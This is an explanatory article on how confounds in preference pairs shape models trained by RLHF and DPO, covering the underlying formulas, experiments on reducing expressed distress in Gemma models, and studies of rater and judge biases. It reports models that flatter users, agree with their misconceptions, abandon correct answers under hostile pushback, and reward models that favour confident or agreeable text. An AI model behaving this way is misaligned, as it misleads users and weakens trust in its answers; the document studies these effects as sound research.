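# Confounds in the preference data used to train language models

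## How preference pairs train a model, and what a confound is

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. They then train it further so that its responses suit its users, and much of this later training uses preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training on the pair shifts the model's output towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

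The two responses in a pair almost always differ in more than one way. The chosen one may be more accurate but also longer, warmer in tone and full of bullet points, and the label does not record which of these differences led to the choice. Measurable properties like these are called response features. A confound is a response feature that differs between chosen and rejected responses because it accompanies the feature the developer wanted the label to reward. A model can learn the confound instead of the intended feature, or learn both.

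### Where the pairs come from

A rater, either a person or a model judge, labels each pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT, were a team of about 40 human contractors. They ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking yielded every pair it contained, so nine responses gave 36 pairs. Any two of these contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the labels were noisy even apart from any confounds.

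Models now do much of this judging. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a Japanese family of open models, describes a typical method. The developers sampled four responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train. A separate model scored most of the responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The developers used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, but only if the highest score was above 6 and at least 2 points above the lowest. This produced about 154,600 pairs for the smaller model and 144,100 for the larger.

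Some pairs need no rater. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes pairing a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or a poem written under an instruction ("start each sentence with the letter g") with a poem written without it. A cruder method is to take the chosen response from a large model and the rejected response from a small one, assuming that the large model usually does better. The developers of the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) built part of their data this way, and before filtering, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one in a significant portion of their pairs.

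Whatever the method, "chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the other one in its pair. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, or both right, and that a model can still learn from the comparison.

### Two ways to train on pairs

The older method goes through a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, its reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1950s work on paired comparisons, connects scores to labels. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B),

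P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. If A leads by 1 the probability is 73%, and if A leads by 2 it is 88%. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until the labels in the data become as probable as possible. With A as the chosen response, the loss for one pair (the quantity that training drives down) is

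−log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI's team had to pick one by convention.

The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. To stop the language model from producing odd text that happens to score well, the objective subtracts a penalty equal to β times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training.

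Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their argument starts from the fact that this penalised objective has an exact solution. The best model for a reward r takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when the expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

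−log σ( β log( π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) ).

Here x is the prompt, A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one. π(A | x) is the probability of A given x under the model being trained, and π_ref(A | x) is the same probability under the frozen reference model. The positive number β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference; LLM-jp-4 was trained with β = 0.5. The expression β log(π / π_ref) serves as the reward, so Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward.

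Both methods therefore fit the same formula to the same labels, so a flaw in the pairs reaches the trained model with either one. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, note that real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which the formula cannot reproduce because it gives each response a single score. But a confound harms the trained model even when Bradley–Terry describes the raters perfectly.

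### What a pair can teach

The reason shows up once the reward is written as a weighted sum of response features:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is the amount of some feature in the response, and each w is a weight that training has to find. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses rewards of this form. In a language model, the features are usually the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. These numbers have no names like "length" or "accuracy", but the algebra is the same as for named features.

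Since the loss contains only r(A) − r(B), it contains only the differences between the features of A and the features of B. Suppose the chosen response is correct, runs to 300 words and uses bullet points, while the rejected response is incorrect, runs to 200 words and also uses bullet points. Count correctness as 1 or 0, length in hundreds of words, and bullet points as 1 or 0. The chosen response has the features (1, 3, 1), the rejected one has (0, 2, 1), and the difference is (1, 1, 0). The reward gap is then

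w(correct) + w(length).

Bullet points have dropped out. Both responses have them, so the pair carries no information about whether they are good or bad.

Now suppose that every pair in the dataset has this same difference, with the chosen response always correct and always a hundred words longer. Training can determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 2, then weights of 2 for correctness and 0 for length fit the data exactly as well as 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. These three reward models score identically on any measure computed from the dataset, but they differ on a new prompt where the correct answer is a hundred words shorter than the incorrect one. The feature difference is then (1, −1, 0), and the three models put the probability of preferring the correct answer at 88%, 50% and 12%.

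More data of the same kind does not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones as the number of pairs grows, but they measure error by how much it changes the predicted reward gaps across the pairs in the dataset. In the example above, an estimate that puts too much weight on length and too little on correctness, by equal amounts, changes none of those gaps. This error therefore counts as zero, and the theorem does not limit how large it can be. Only pairs in which the two features do not vary together can separate their weights. Statisticians say that a dataset with enough of these pairs has overlap.

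DPO behaves the same way under a similar simplification. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) considers a model whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features, up to a rescaling. DPO on such a model reduces to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the feature differences as inputs. The weights it finds are changes from the reference model, so any tendency toward long answers that the reference model already had remains, and training on the pairs strengthens or weakens it. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), splits the implicit reward gap into a core part, which reflects the real preference, and a spurious part, which only correlates with it, and either part can lower the loss.

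This account is simplified, because a real network changes its features during training as well as its weights. That gives training more ways to fit the labels, but it does not add information that the pairs never contained.

### Three problems under one name

Papers on preference training use "spurious correlation" for at least three different troubles, and a repair for one can be useless against another.

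If a developer takes every chosen response from a large model and every rejected response from a small one, and the large model happens to use more headings, headings will predict the label. They are then a confound, because no rater rewarded them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how strong this signal is. If the large model uses headings in a fraction p of its responses and the small model in a fraction q, a guess based on headings alone picks the chosen response with probability ½ + ½|p − q|. If the fractions are 60% and 20%, the guess is right 70% of the time. Their standard for clean data is that a guess based on any unwanted feature should be right exactly half the time. A dataset can meet this standard even if every response has headings, as long as they appear equally in chosen and rejected responses. The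 remedy is to select, build or edit the pairs until headings no longer predict the label.

A **rater bias** is an unwanted preference in the rater, as when a model judge picks the longer of two equally accurate answers. The labels themselves reflect this preference, so rearranging the pairs does not remove it. Rearranging can even make the problem worse, because a pair that differs only in length, labelled by the same judge, clearly teaches the model being trained to prefer longer answers. Frauen and colleagues point out that when a judge biased towards long responses is the only source of scores in an evaluation, more judged examples make the biased estimate more precise but never recover the true one. Correcting the bias requires something beyond the existing labels, such as different raters, new instructions to the same raters, trusted reference labels, or a later correction to the reward.

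Preference data can be confounded by who the users are. Members of an academic forum, for example, ask formal questions and also vote for formal answers, so a model trained on their votes learns that forum's preferences as if everyone shared them. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats the forum as a common cause of the prompt and the label, and averages over forums during training to cancel its influence. This works only if the dataset records where each pair came from. Editing the responses would not address this confound, and neither would replacing the voters, who reported their own preferences accurately.

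Part of the confusion comes from terminology. In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which fits the forum example. Experimenters use "confound" more loosely, for anything that varies along with what they are testing, and that usage suits preference pairs better.

Some papers also mix these categories. Moya and colleagues assume that human preferences stay the same when only the spurious features of a response change. But to illustrate where spurious features come from, they describe annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses at equal quality. Read literally, this example violates the assumption, since it describes a rater bias rather than the confound their theory covers.

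Researchers can tell the two apart with data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a study of models trained to predict preferences, looked at length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with human labels and +0.36 with the labels of a strong reward model. The raters' mild dislike of these features is a poor explanation for the reward model's preference for them, so at least some of that preference probably came from something other than the raters' taste.

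### Saying what the label should reward

All of these definitions require someone to decide which features are unwanted, because the data cannot settle that. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length and stylistic bias as examples of factors with no causal influence on the true reward. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for many uses, but not all developers share it. The LLM-jp-4 team discarded any pair in which one final answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a model for Cantonese, instead required the chosen response to have the longer final answer, even when that meant passing over higher-scoring candidates. The same gap in length would therefore be a confound in the first dataset and part of the specification in the second.

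A developer's own preferences can also change between training and evaluation. When ranking responses for training, InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The final evaluations therefore treated readiness to comply with such requests as a fault, although it had been a wanted feature in the training rankings.

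Confidence needs the same kind of decision, and the right answer depends on the prompt. A reply to an arithmetic question should give a definite number, but a reply that is just as definite about the cause of a stranger's headache has a defect. A rater who labels both replies "confident" has recorded a strength and a defect as the same feature.

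## An example: expressed distress and commitment to an answer

Some language models reply with apologies, self-blame or statements of despair when a user keeps telling them they are wrong. The term "expressed distress" refers only to this wording, not to any inner state. A developer who wants less of it can build preference pairs with a calm reply as the chosen response and a distressed reply as the rejected one. But distressed replies often give up as well. If the calm replies more often commit to a definite answer, training on the pairs rewards commitment as well as calm.

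Researchers ran two experiments of this kind in 2026 on Gemma, Google's family of open models. The smaller one included a control arm and a count of the confound. The larger one had neither, but its effect was much stronger.

### One pool of replies, two sets of pairs

ebt005 describes the smaller experiment in *gemma-2-9b-it DGS Phase-4 DPO adapter*, a model card (the documentation page for a published model). The experiment used Gemma-2-9b-it, a model with about nine billion parameters, to test whether training away the words of distress also changes three less verbal signs of difficulty: the answer margin (roughly, how far the model's preferred option leads the alternatives), how often repeated samples disagree, and how often the model gives no answer. ebt005 preregistered the design, fixing the procedure and the standard for success in advance.

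The model answered 600 four-option science questions once each, and ebt005 kept the 573 questions it answered correctly. ebt005 then sent the model the same hostile message after each answer, falsely saying that the answer was wrong. It sampled four replies to this message for every question, and four more for the 302 questions that had drawn the most distress, for a total of 3,499 replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply for distress out of 10. The mean score was 1.39 and the highest was 4, so the judge was mostly separating mild distress from none.

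Two sets of preference pairs came from this pool. In the distress arm (arm A), the chosen reply was the less distressed one. In the length arm (arm B), it was the shorter one, by at least 40 words and typically by about 73. Of the length arm's 329 pairs, 269 used a question that also appeared in the distress arm. ebt005 then trained one model on each set by DPO, with identical settings.

On questions that neither model had seen in training, the distress arm removed 65.8% of the distress language that followed the hostile message, and the length arm removed 34.2%. The preregistered plan required the distress arm to remove at least 80% before the other measures could count as a clean test, so ebt005 reported those measures without treating them as one. The gap between the answer margin after a hostile message and after a neutral one was as large in the distress arm as in the original model.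 Distress language was the only one of the study's six outcomes that the distress arm changed more than the length arm did.

This is one small study by one author, with one training run per arm, so nobody knows how much the percentages would vary across repeated runs. The full results were in a repository that was private when the card appeared. They would be worth checking because 65.8 and 34.2 add up to exactly 100, which may be a coincidence or may mean that one figure was mistakenly entered as 100 minus the other.

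### What a control arm removes

The length arm is a control arm, a second model trained in the same way on pairs chosen by an unrelated criterion. Any round of DPO can change how a model writes, whatever the pairs were meant to teach, and a control arm estimates how much of the change would have happened anyway. Without the length arm, ebt005 would have attributed the whole 65.8% reduction to the distress pairs, although about half of it also appeared in the length arm, whose pairs had never been sorted by distress.

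Unrelated training can also raise the same measure on some prompts and lower it on others. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the larger Gemma-3-27B on 1,868 ordinary instructions. This was a control for their main method, which trains a model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. After 20 rejections, the control's rate of high distress on maths puzzles was 46.7%, down from 89.3% in the original model, but on everyday user requests it rose from 62.4% to 78.4%. An average over the two prompt sets would have hidden most of the change. They suggest that the training made the model more confident, which reduces distress when a puzzle has one right answer but increases it when a request has none. They did not test this explanation, but the results show that a control has to be run on every evaluation used for the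 main method.

The same control also looked less sycophantic on a multiple-choice test. Gautam and colleagues traced part of that gain to format. The original model failed to give a readable answer letter on 26 of 200 questions, while the control failed on only 3. A model that commits to an answer more often can therefore score better on a test meant to measure something else, such as sycophancy.

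Length is a convenient criterion for a control arm, but not a neutral one. A short reply has less room for apology, so pairs sorted by length probably differ in distress too. Suppose, as a simplification, that the effects of different features add up. For any outcome,

change in A − change in B = (d_A − d_B)·e_d + (c_A − c_B)·e_c + (l_A − l_B)·e_l.

Here d, c and l are the average differences between chosen and rejected replies in distress, commitment and length, and each e is how much training on one unit of the corresponding difference changes the outcome. The general effect of DPO is the same in both arms, so it cancels. The other effects cancel only where the two arms have equal differences. If the shorter replies in the length arm were also calmer, subtracting that arm's result removes part of the effect the experiment was designed to find, and the distress pairs had a larger effect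 than the 31.6-point gap between the arms suggests. The subtraction also removes an effect of length that the distress arm may not have had.

A different control arm could assign labels by coin toss. This would balance every feature on average, but it may change the model less than any consistent criterion would. Another could use pairs matched for distress in which only the chosen reply commits to an answer, which would measure the effect of commitment directly.

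### The commitment imbalance

ebt005 also made a pair audit, a count of how chosen and rejected replies differ. In 28% of the distress arm's pairs, the chosen reply commits to an answer and the rejected one does not. In the length arm the figure is 34%. The card concludes that the distress arm "also trains toward committing to an answer".

That conclusion is plausible, but checking it requires the net imbalance, which is the share of pairs in which only the chosen reply commits minus the share in which only the rejected reply commits. Pairs in which both replies commit, or neither does, don't affect it. The card does not give the second share for either arm, so the table uses invented counts to show how much the net imbalance depends on it.

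| Only the rejected reply commits (distress arm / length arm) | Net imbalance, distress arm | Net imbalance, length arm | Left over after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 28 points | 34 points | −6 points |
| 5% / 20% | 23 points | 14 points | +9 points |
| 25% / 10% | 3 points | 24 points | −21 points |

In the first row, the length arm controls well for commitment, though it slightly overcorrects. In the second, it removes only part of the imbalance. In the third, the distress arm hardly trains commitment, so subtracting the length arm introduces a bias. The length arm therefore controls for commitment at least partly if its net imbalance has the same sign as the distress arm's, but the published figures do not show how well.

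The formula from Curci and colleagues gives the size of the signal. If there are no pairs in which only the rejected reply commits, guessing that the committed reply was chosen is right in 64% of the distress arm's pairs. If 28% of pairs are like that, the guess is right half the time and commitment is not a confound. The card's repository includes the length arm's pairs, so anyone can count how many of those have only a committed rejected reply. Sorting the pairs by whether both replies commit would also show how much of the distress difference remains when commitment is equal.

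The imbalance would have been a bigger problem if the answer margin had changed, because it would have been unclear whether calmer wording or extra commitment was responsible. But the margin did not change, even though the training data may have encouraged both. The result for missing answers is harder to interpret. Commitment training should affect that outcome most directly, but the card compares it only with the length arm. If both arms had reduced the number of missing answers equally, the comparison would show no difference.

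The audit also does not show which answer a reply commits to. The experiment used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so a reply to the hostile message could commit either by defending the right option or by calmly switching to a wrong one. Both count as committed, but only the first is desirable. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a comparison of sixty models, separately records whether a model abandons its position and how it speaks while doing so. It found that newer models hold their position more often than older ones, so the pattern in Gemma 2, a model from 2024, may not carry over to current models.

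### The larger experiment

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied Gemma-3-27B, which produces far stronger distress. They gave it number puzzles designed to be unsolvable and rejected every answer it gave. A model judge rated frustration from 0 to 10, and over 70% of the eight-turn conversations reached 5 or more. Models outside the Gemma and Gemini families reached that level less than 1% of the time.

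Soligo and colleagues got calm replies from the same model by adding reassurance to the prompts, including an instruction to stay positive because "whether you find a solution or prove it's impossible, both are wins". This lowered the mean frustration score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or higher. They therefore kept only conversations that scored 0 or 1 at every turn, and removed the reassurance from the prompts before training. Each of the 280 pairs combined one of these calm replies with a reply to the same puzzle, at the same turn, that scored 3 or higher.

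One pass of DPO over these pairs cut the share of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%, averaged over all evaluations. Frustration also fell on ordinary text questions, although every training pair concerned a number puzzle. Training the model only to imitate the calm replies, without the rejected ones, did not reduce frustration.

The DPO experiment had no control arm, but this matters little for the main result. If unrelated DPO reduced frustration by the same proportion as the length arm did in Gemma 2, the rate would have fallen from 35% to about 23%, far above 0.3%. A control arm could have helped identify which difference within the pairs caused the effect. Besides changing the tone of the replies, the reassurance stated that a proof of impossibility would count as success, so the calm replies may have been more likely to question the puzzle. Once the reassurance was removed from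 the prompts, any such tendency became another difference between the chosen and rejected replies.

The calm replies were also shorter, averaging 380 words against 698 for the model's ordinary replies to the same puzzles. They contained more prose and fewer figures, with words making up 68.8% of the items in them, against 45.7%. Neither difference transferred to any important extent, though a developer who saw these numbers before training would reasonably have expected shorter replies with a larger share of words. On a test set of puzzles with varied styles of rejection, the trained model averaged 433 words and the original 447, and the share of words was 50.3%, against 49.2%. Imitation training on the same short replies, mixed with some general instruction data, raised the average to 836 words.

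An imbalance in the pairs is therefore a reason to measure the trained model, but it cannot replace that measurement. This also applies to the 28% figure for Gemma 2, which describes the data. The card contains no evidence that the model from the distress arm commits to an answer more often than the model from the length arm.

The results of the two experiments also seem to conflict on how deeply the training changes the model. Soligo and colleagues found that emotion-related signals inside the network fell along with the expressed distress, even when the trained model processed the same distressed text as the original. In Gemma 2, the margin between answer options did not change. But the experiments differ in their models, strength of training and measures. The internal signals were based on the network's tendency towards emotion words, which is much closer to what the pairs rewarded than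 the answer margin is.

### Which reply commits

The rating scale that Soligo and colleagues used makes it hard to separate commitment from distress. They instructed the judge to count only openly emotional language as negative emotion, not long effort or repeated attempts. But their example for a score of 3 or 4 was "this is crazy, i give up", and 88% of the rejected replies had those scores. Some of the correlation between distress and giving up may therefore come from the scale. A reply that gave up on the puzzle could score low if it was calm, but high enough to be rejected if it included an exclamation of frustration.

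Their appendix prints extracts from three pairs, and the direction of commitment in them differs from what the Gemma 2 audit would suggest. In the most distressed example, the model must get from $16 to $57 by adding $11, adding $15 and doubling, each exactly once, without passing through $32. In the rejected reply, the model exclaims that it gives up, suggests that something may be wrong with the question, and ends with "Solution: No Solution". This answer is correct, because the six possible orders give only 58, 69, 73 or 84. In the chosen reply, which scored 0 for frustration, the model is still going through the possibilities when the extract ends. If the full reply never reached a conclusion, this pair penalised the correct answer because of the tone around it.

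In another example, the task is to make 57 cents from exactly six coins, including at least one quarter and one dime. The chosen reply calmly starts to explain why a solution might be impossible, but a quarter, three dimes and two pennies make 57 cents. The rejected extract is about the $16 puzzle instead. This may be an editing slip in the appendix. If the training file contained the same mismatch, that pair violated DPO's basic assumption that both replies answer the same prompt.

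In the mildest example, neither extract reaches an answer. The chosen reply again has a score of 0 but includes the words "I feel terrible", so the calm side of the data contained some distress language too.

Three extracts picked as illustrations cannot show which way the other 277 pairs lean. Counting how many lean each way would be easy, because the puzzle prompts required a final line beginning "Solution:". The count would need at least three categories: a proposed solution, a statement that none exists, and no final line. A simple yes-or-no count of commitment would treat a confident equation and "No Solution" as equal, although the equation is a worse reply to an unsolvable puzzle.

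### Checking whether the model learned to give up

Giving up is central to the concern about distress in *Gemma Needs Help*. A plain-language post with the same title describes the problem first as one of reliability, since a model that abandons tasks in the middle of a crisis is less useful. Training that made the model more persistent would therefore be welcome, but in the Gemma 2 study, which was meant to isolate the words of distress, greater persistence is a confound.

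Soligo and colleagues considered whether their pairs had taught the model to abandon hard tasks. They compared the original and trained models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, a mixed set of reasoning problems, and questions built around common misconceptions, and found no loss on any of them. This rules out a general drop in ability or effort, but the tests do not recreate the situation that caused the frustration, in which a user rejects one answer after another. That difference matters, because when they replaced the rejections with neutral remarks such as "Okay", frustration stayed flat from turn to turn, even on the impossible puzzles.

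Later work on the same model shows that ordinary accuracy can hold steady while a related skill declines. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated calmly, and on 1,500 episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error. They then trained comparison models, each with one change to the training data. One had neutral instead of calm narration, and another had no error-fixing episodes.

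Rejection normally raises the model's frustration score. The full recipe, which combined calm narration with error-fixing episodes, reduced that rise by 1.78 points on a ten-point scale. Neutral narration with the episodes reduced it by 1.20 points, and calm narration without them by 1.18, so much of the benefit did not require a calm tone. With the full recipe, the model repaired faulty reasoning more often than the original model did. With calm narration alone, it did so two to three percentage points less often than the original, although its accuracy on ordinary problems had not changed.

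Two other treatments reduced frustration by about as much and would have looked successful on the frustration score alone, but they did more harm. Training towards a joyful persona cut the share of planted errors that the model caught from 40.5% to 24.5%. Training on invented documents that presented failure more positively lowered the rate of successful repairs by almost 23 percentage points.

Each of these comparison models differs from the full recipe in one named ingredient, which is an advantage over the length arm in Gemma 2. In a similar test for the 280 pairs, researchers would give the original and trained models solvable problems, tell them over several turns that their correct answers are wrong, and count how often each model keeps the right answer, switches to a wrong one, or stops answering.

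## What human raters and model judges are known to reward

In both Gemma experiments, a model judge scored replies for one feature, distress. Most preference data come from raters who pick the better response overall, so the labels also reflect whatever else those raters like. Past research suggests checking first for agreement with the user, confident wording, hedging, length, emotional validation, and resemblance to the rater's own writing. Any of these can be a fair sign of quality, so raters are not necessarily wrong to reward them.

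### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature raises a response's chance of being chosen when the other features are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

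Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response was preferred, though authoritative wording was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. Sharma and colleagues reported one combined effect for agreement with views the user stated and views the user only implied, because the regression estimates for the two were too closely correlated to separate.

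Raters may reward agreement because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three datasets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website vote between two models' responses) and Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). A model judge rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and separately assessed whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

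| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Guessing that people chose the more agreeable response, with a coin toss for ties, is right for 55% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 54% in Chatbot Arena and 51% in Community Alignment. The effect that Sharma and colleagues found therefore reappears, but it is small and depends on who is judging. In HH-RLHF, the agreement that raters rewarded was mostly warranted. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, so there is much less reason to treat agreement as a sign of quality in that dataset. These comparisons do not adjust for other differences between the responses, such as length.

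Agreement with users can be a confound even when every label is correct. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, a model may learn to agree in general, including with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend counting valid and invalid claims separately and reweighting the data so that training does not push the model to agree with users who need correction.

Some raters choose the agreeable response because they cannot tell that it is false. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They asked crowdworkers without internet access to choose between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Flattery is a poor explanation for their mistakes, because they had not stated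 the misconceptions themselves.

The reward model for Claude 2 scored a response that agreed with a user's misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. But the agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no details, so the difference in scores also reflects detail and polish. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model still scored the agreeing response higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

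### Confident wording

Human raters can miss errors when a response sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

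The instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison to avoid mixing a difference in commitment with the difference in tone. In a separate analysis of raters' overall quality scores, a refusal lowered the score more than any other kind of error, and much more than a factual error did.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Some of this may be justified, since writers who know their subject often do sound surer, and Hosking and colleagues do not claim to know which causes which. Rewarding more complex language, which correlated with quality at 0.53, was better justified in their data, because complex responses contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' own count. However, the crowdworkers' error counts barely changed with complexity.

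Asking raters about one feature at a time does not fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses that had been written for a different prompt. The swap made these responses irrelevant but no less factual, yet the crowdworkers reported more factual errors and internal contradictions in them. Their poor overall impression had affected the separate scores. The same could happen in a dataset like the one for Gemma, where a rater asked only about distress might give a higher distress score to a reply that gives up, just because it is a worse reply.

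*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that annotators under time pressure fall back on superficial features, and that when a response has both strengths and weaknesses, they judge it by whichever stands out. A forced choice then records their uncertainty as a preference. Its proposed remedies include realistic deadlines and an "unsure" option that carries no penalty.

### Expressed uncertainty

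Human raters are slightly less likely to prefer a response that contains a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for phrases that express certainty or uncertainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Someone guessing which text was chosen from hedging alone would therefore be right only 50.3% of the time, but this figure is low mainly because most texts contain no hedge. In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also preferred plain texts to those with phrases like "I'm certain".

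A reward model trained on these datasets had a much clearer preference. Zhou and colleagues had it score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers opened. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Model judges can penalise hedges severely. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4o added hedges or expressions of certainty to existing answers without changing their content. Model judges then marked each answer right or wrong with a reference answer in front of them. On correct answers written by GPT-4, hedging had these effects:

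| Judge | Marked correct, plain | Marked correct, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Human judges given the same task were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample was only 100 answers, but the contrast with the weaker judges is large. The result is also compatible with the findings of Zhou and colleagues, because people who have a reference answer can check the content and ignore the hedge, while people choosing the response they prefer often have nothing to check against.

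Penalising hedges can be reasonable because hedged answers are often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked models from 2023 to state their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Suppose a rater sees one answer of each kind, knows that exactly one is right, and cannot check either. If the two answers are otherwise independent, the confident one is right about 71% of the time, so choosing it is sensible.

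This reasoning fails when the hedge is unrelated to correctness, as in the test with added hedges. It also creates a problem after training, because when a model learns to drop its hedges, readers lose the information that made them useful. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), which measures several biases in recent reward models, a reward model that can judge the answer should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. It should therefore penalise hedging only when the answer is correct. An audit of preference pairs that counts hedges without recording correctness cannot show whether the penalty is justified.

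### Length

A preference for long responses is the best-known bias of model judges, but recent measurements differ on its size. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost none in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. The largest bias measured was 0.010, and for 17 of the judges it was below 0.005. According to the paper, this result comes from a single scoring rubric and one way of measuring length, and may not hold for other tasks.

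*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. In some pairs, the longer response contained added filler, and in others the shorter response had lost part of its content. Claude and GPT-4o penalised the filler and rewarded the complete answer, whereas the Gemini and Llama judges preferred the longer response in both cases.

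Length is a fair sign of quality when the extra words answer more of the question. The total effect of length on a judge's choices combines credit for these fuller answers with a preference for padding. An adjustment for length alone, like the style and sentiment controls on some public leaderboards, can therefore also remove credit for completeness. Human raters do not necessarily share the preference for padding. In the comparison of five features described earlier, people on average slightly disliked the features that a strong reward model favoured.

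A judge with little length bias can still be a poor judge. In *Reliability without Validity*, GPT-4o's agreement score on a harder set of comparisons was 0.309, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875.

### Emotional tone and the state of the rater

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied how emotional values enter a model judge's instructions. They selected 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy. They then had Claude Opus write a scoring rubric for each. The instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics openly rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric gave credit to responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric gave credit for avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

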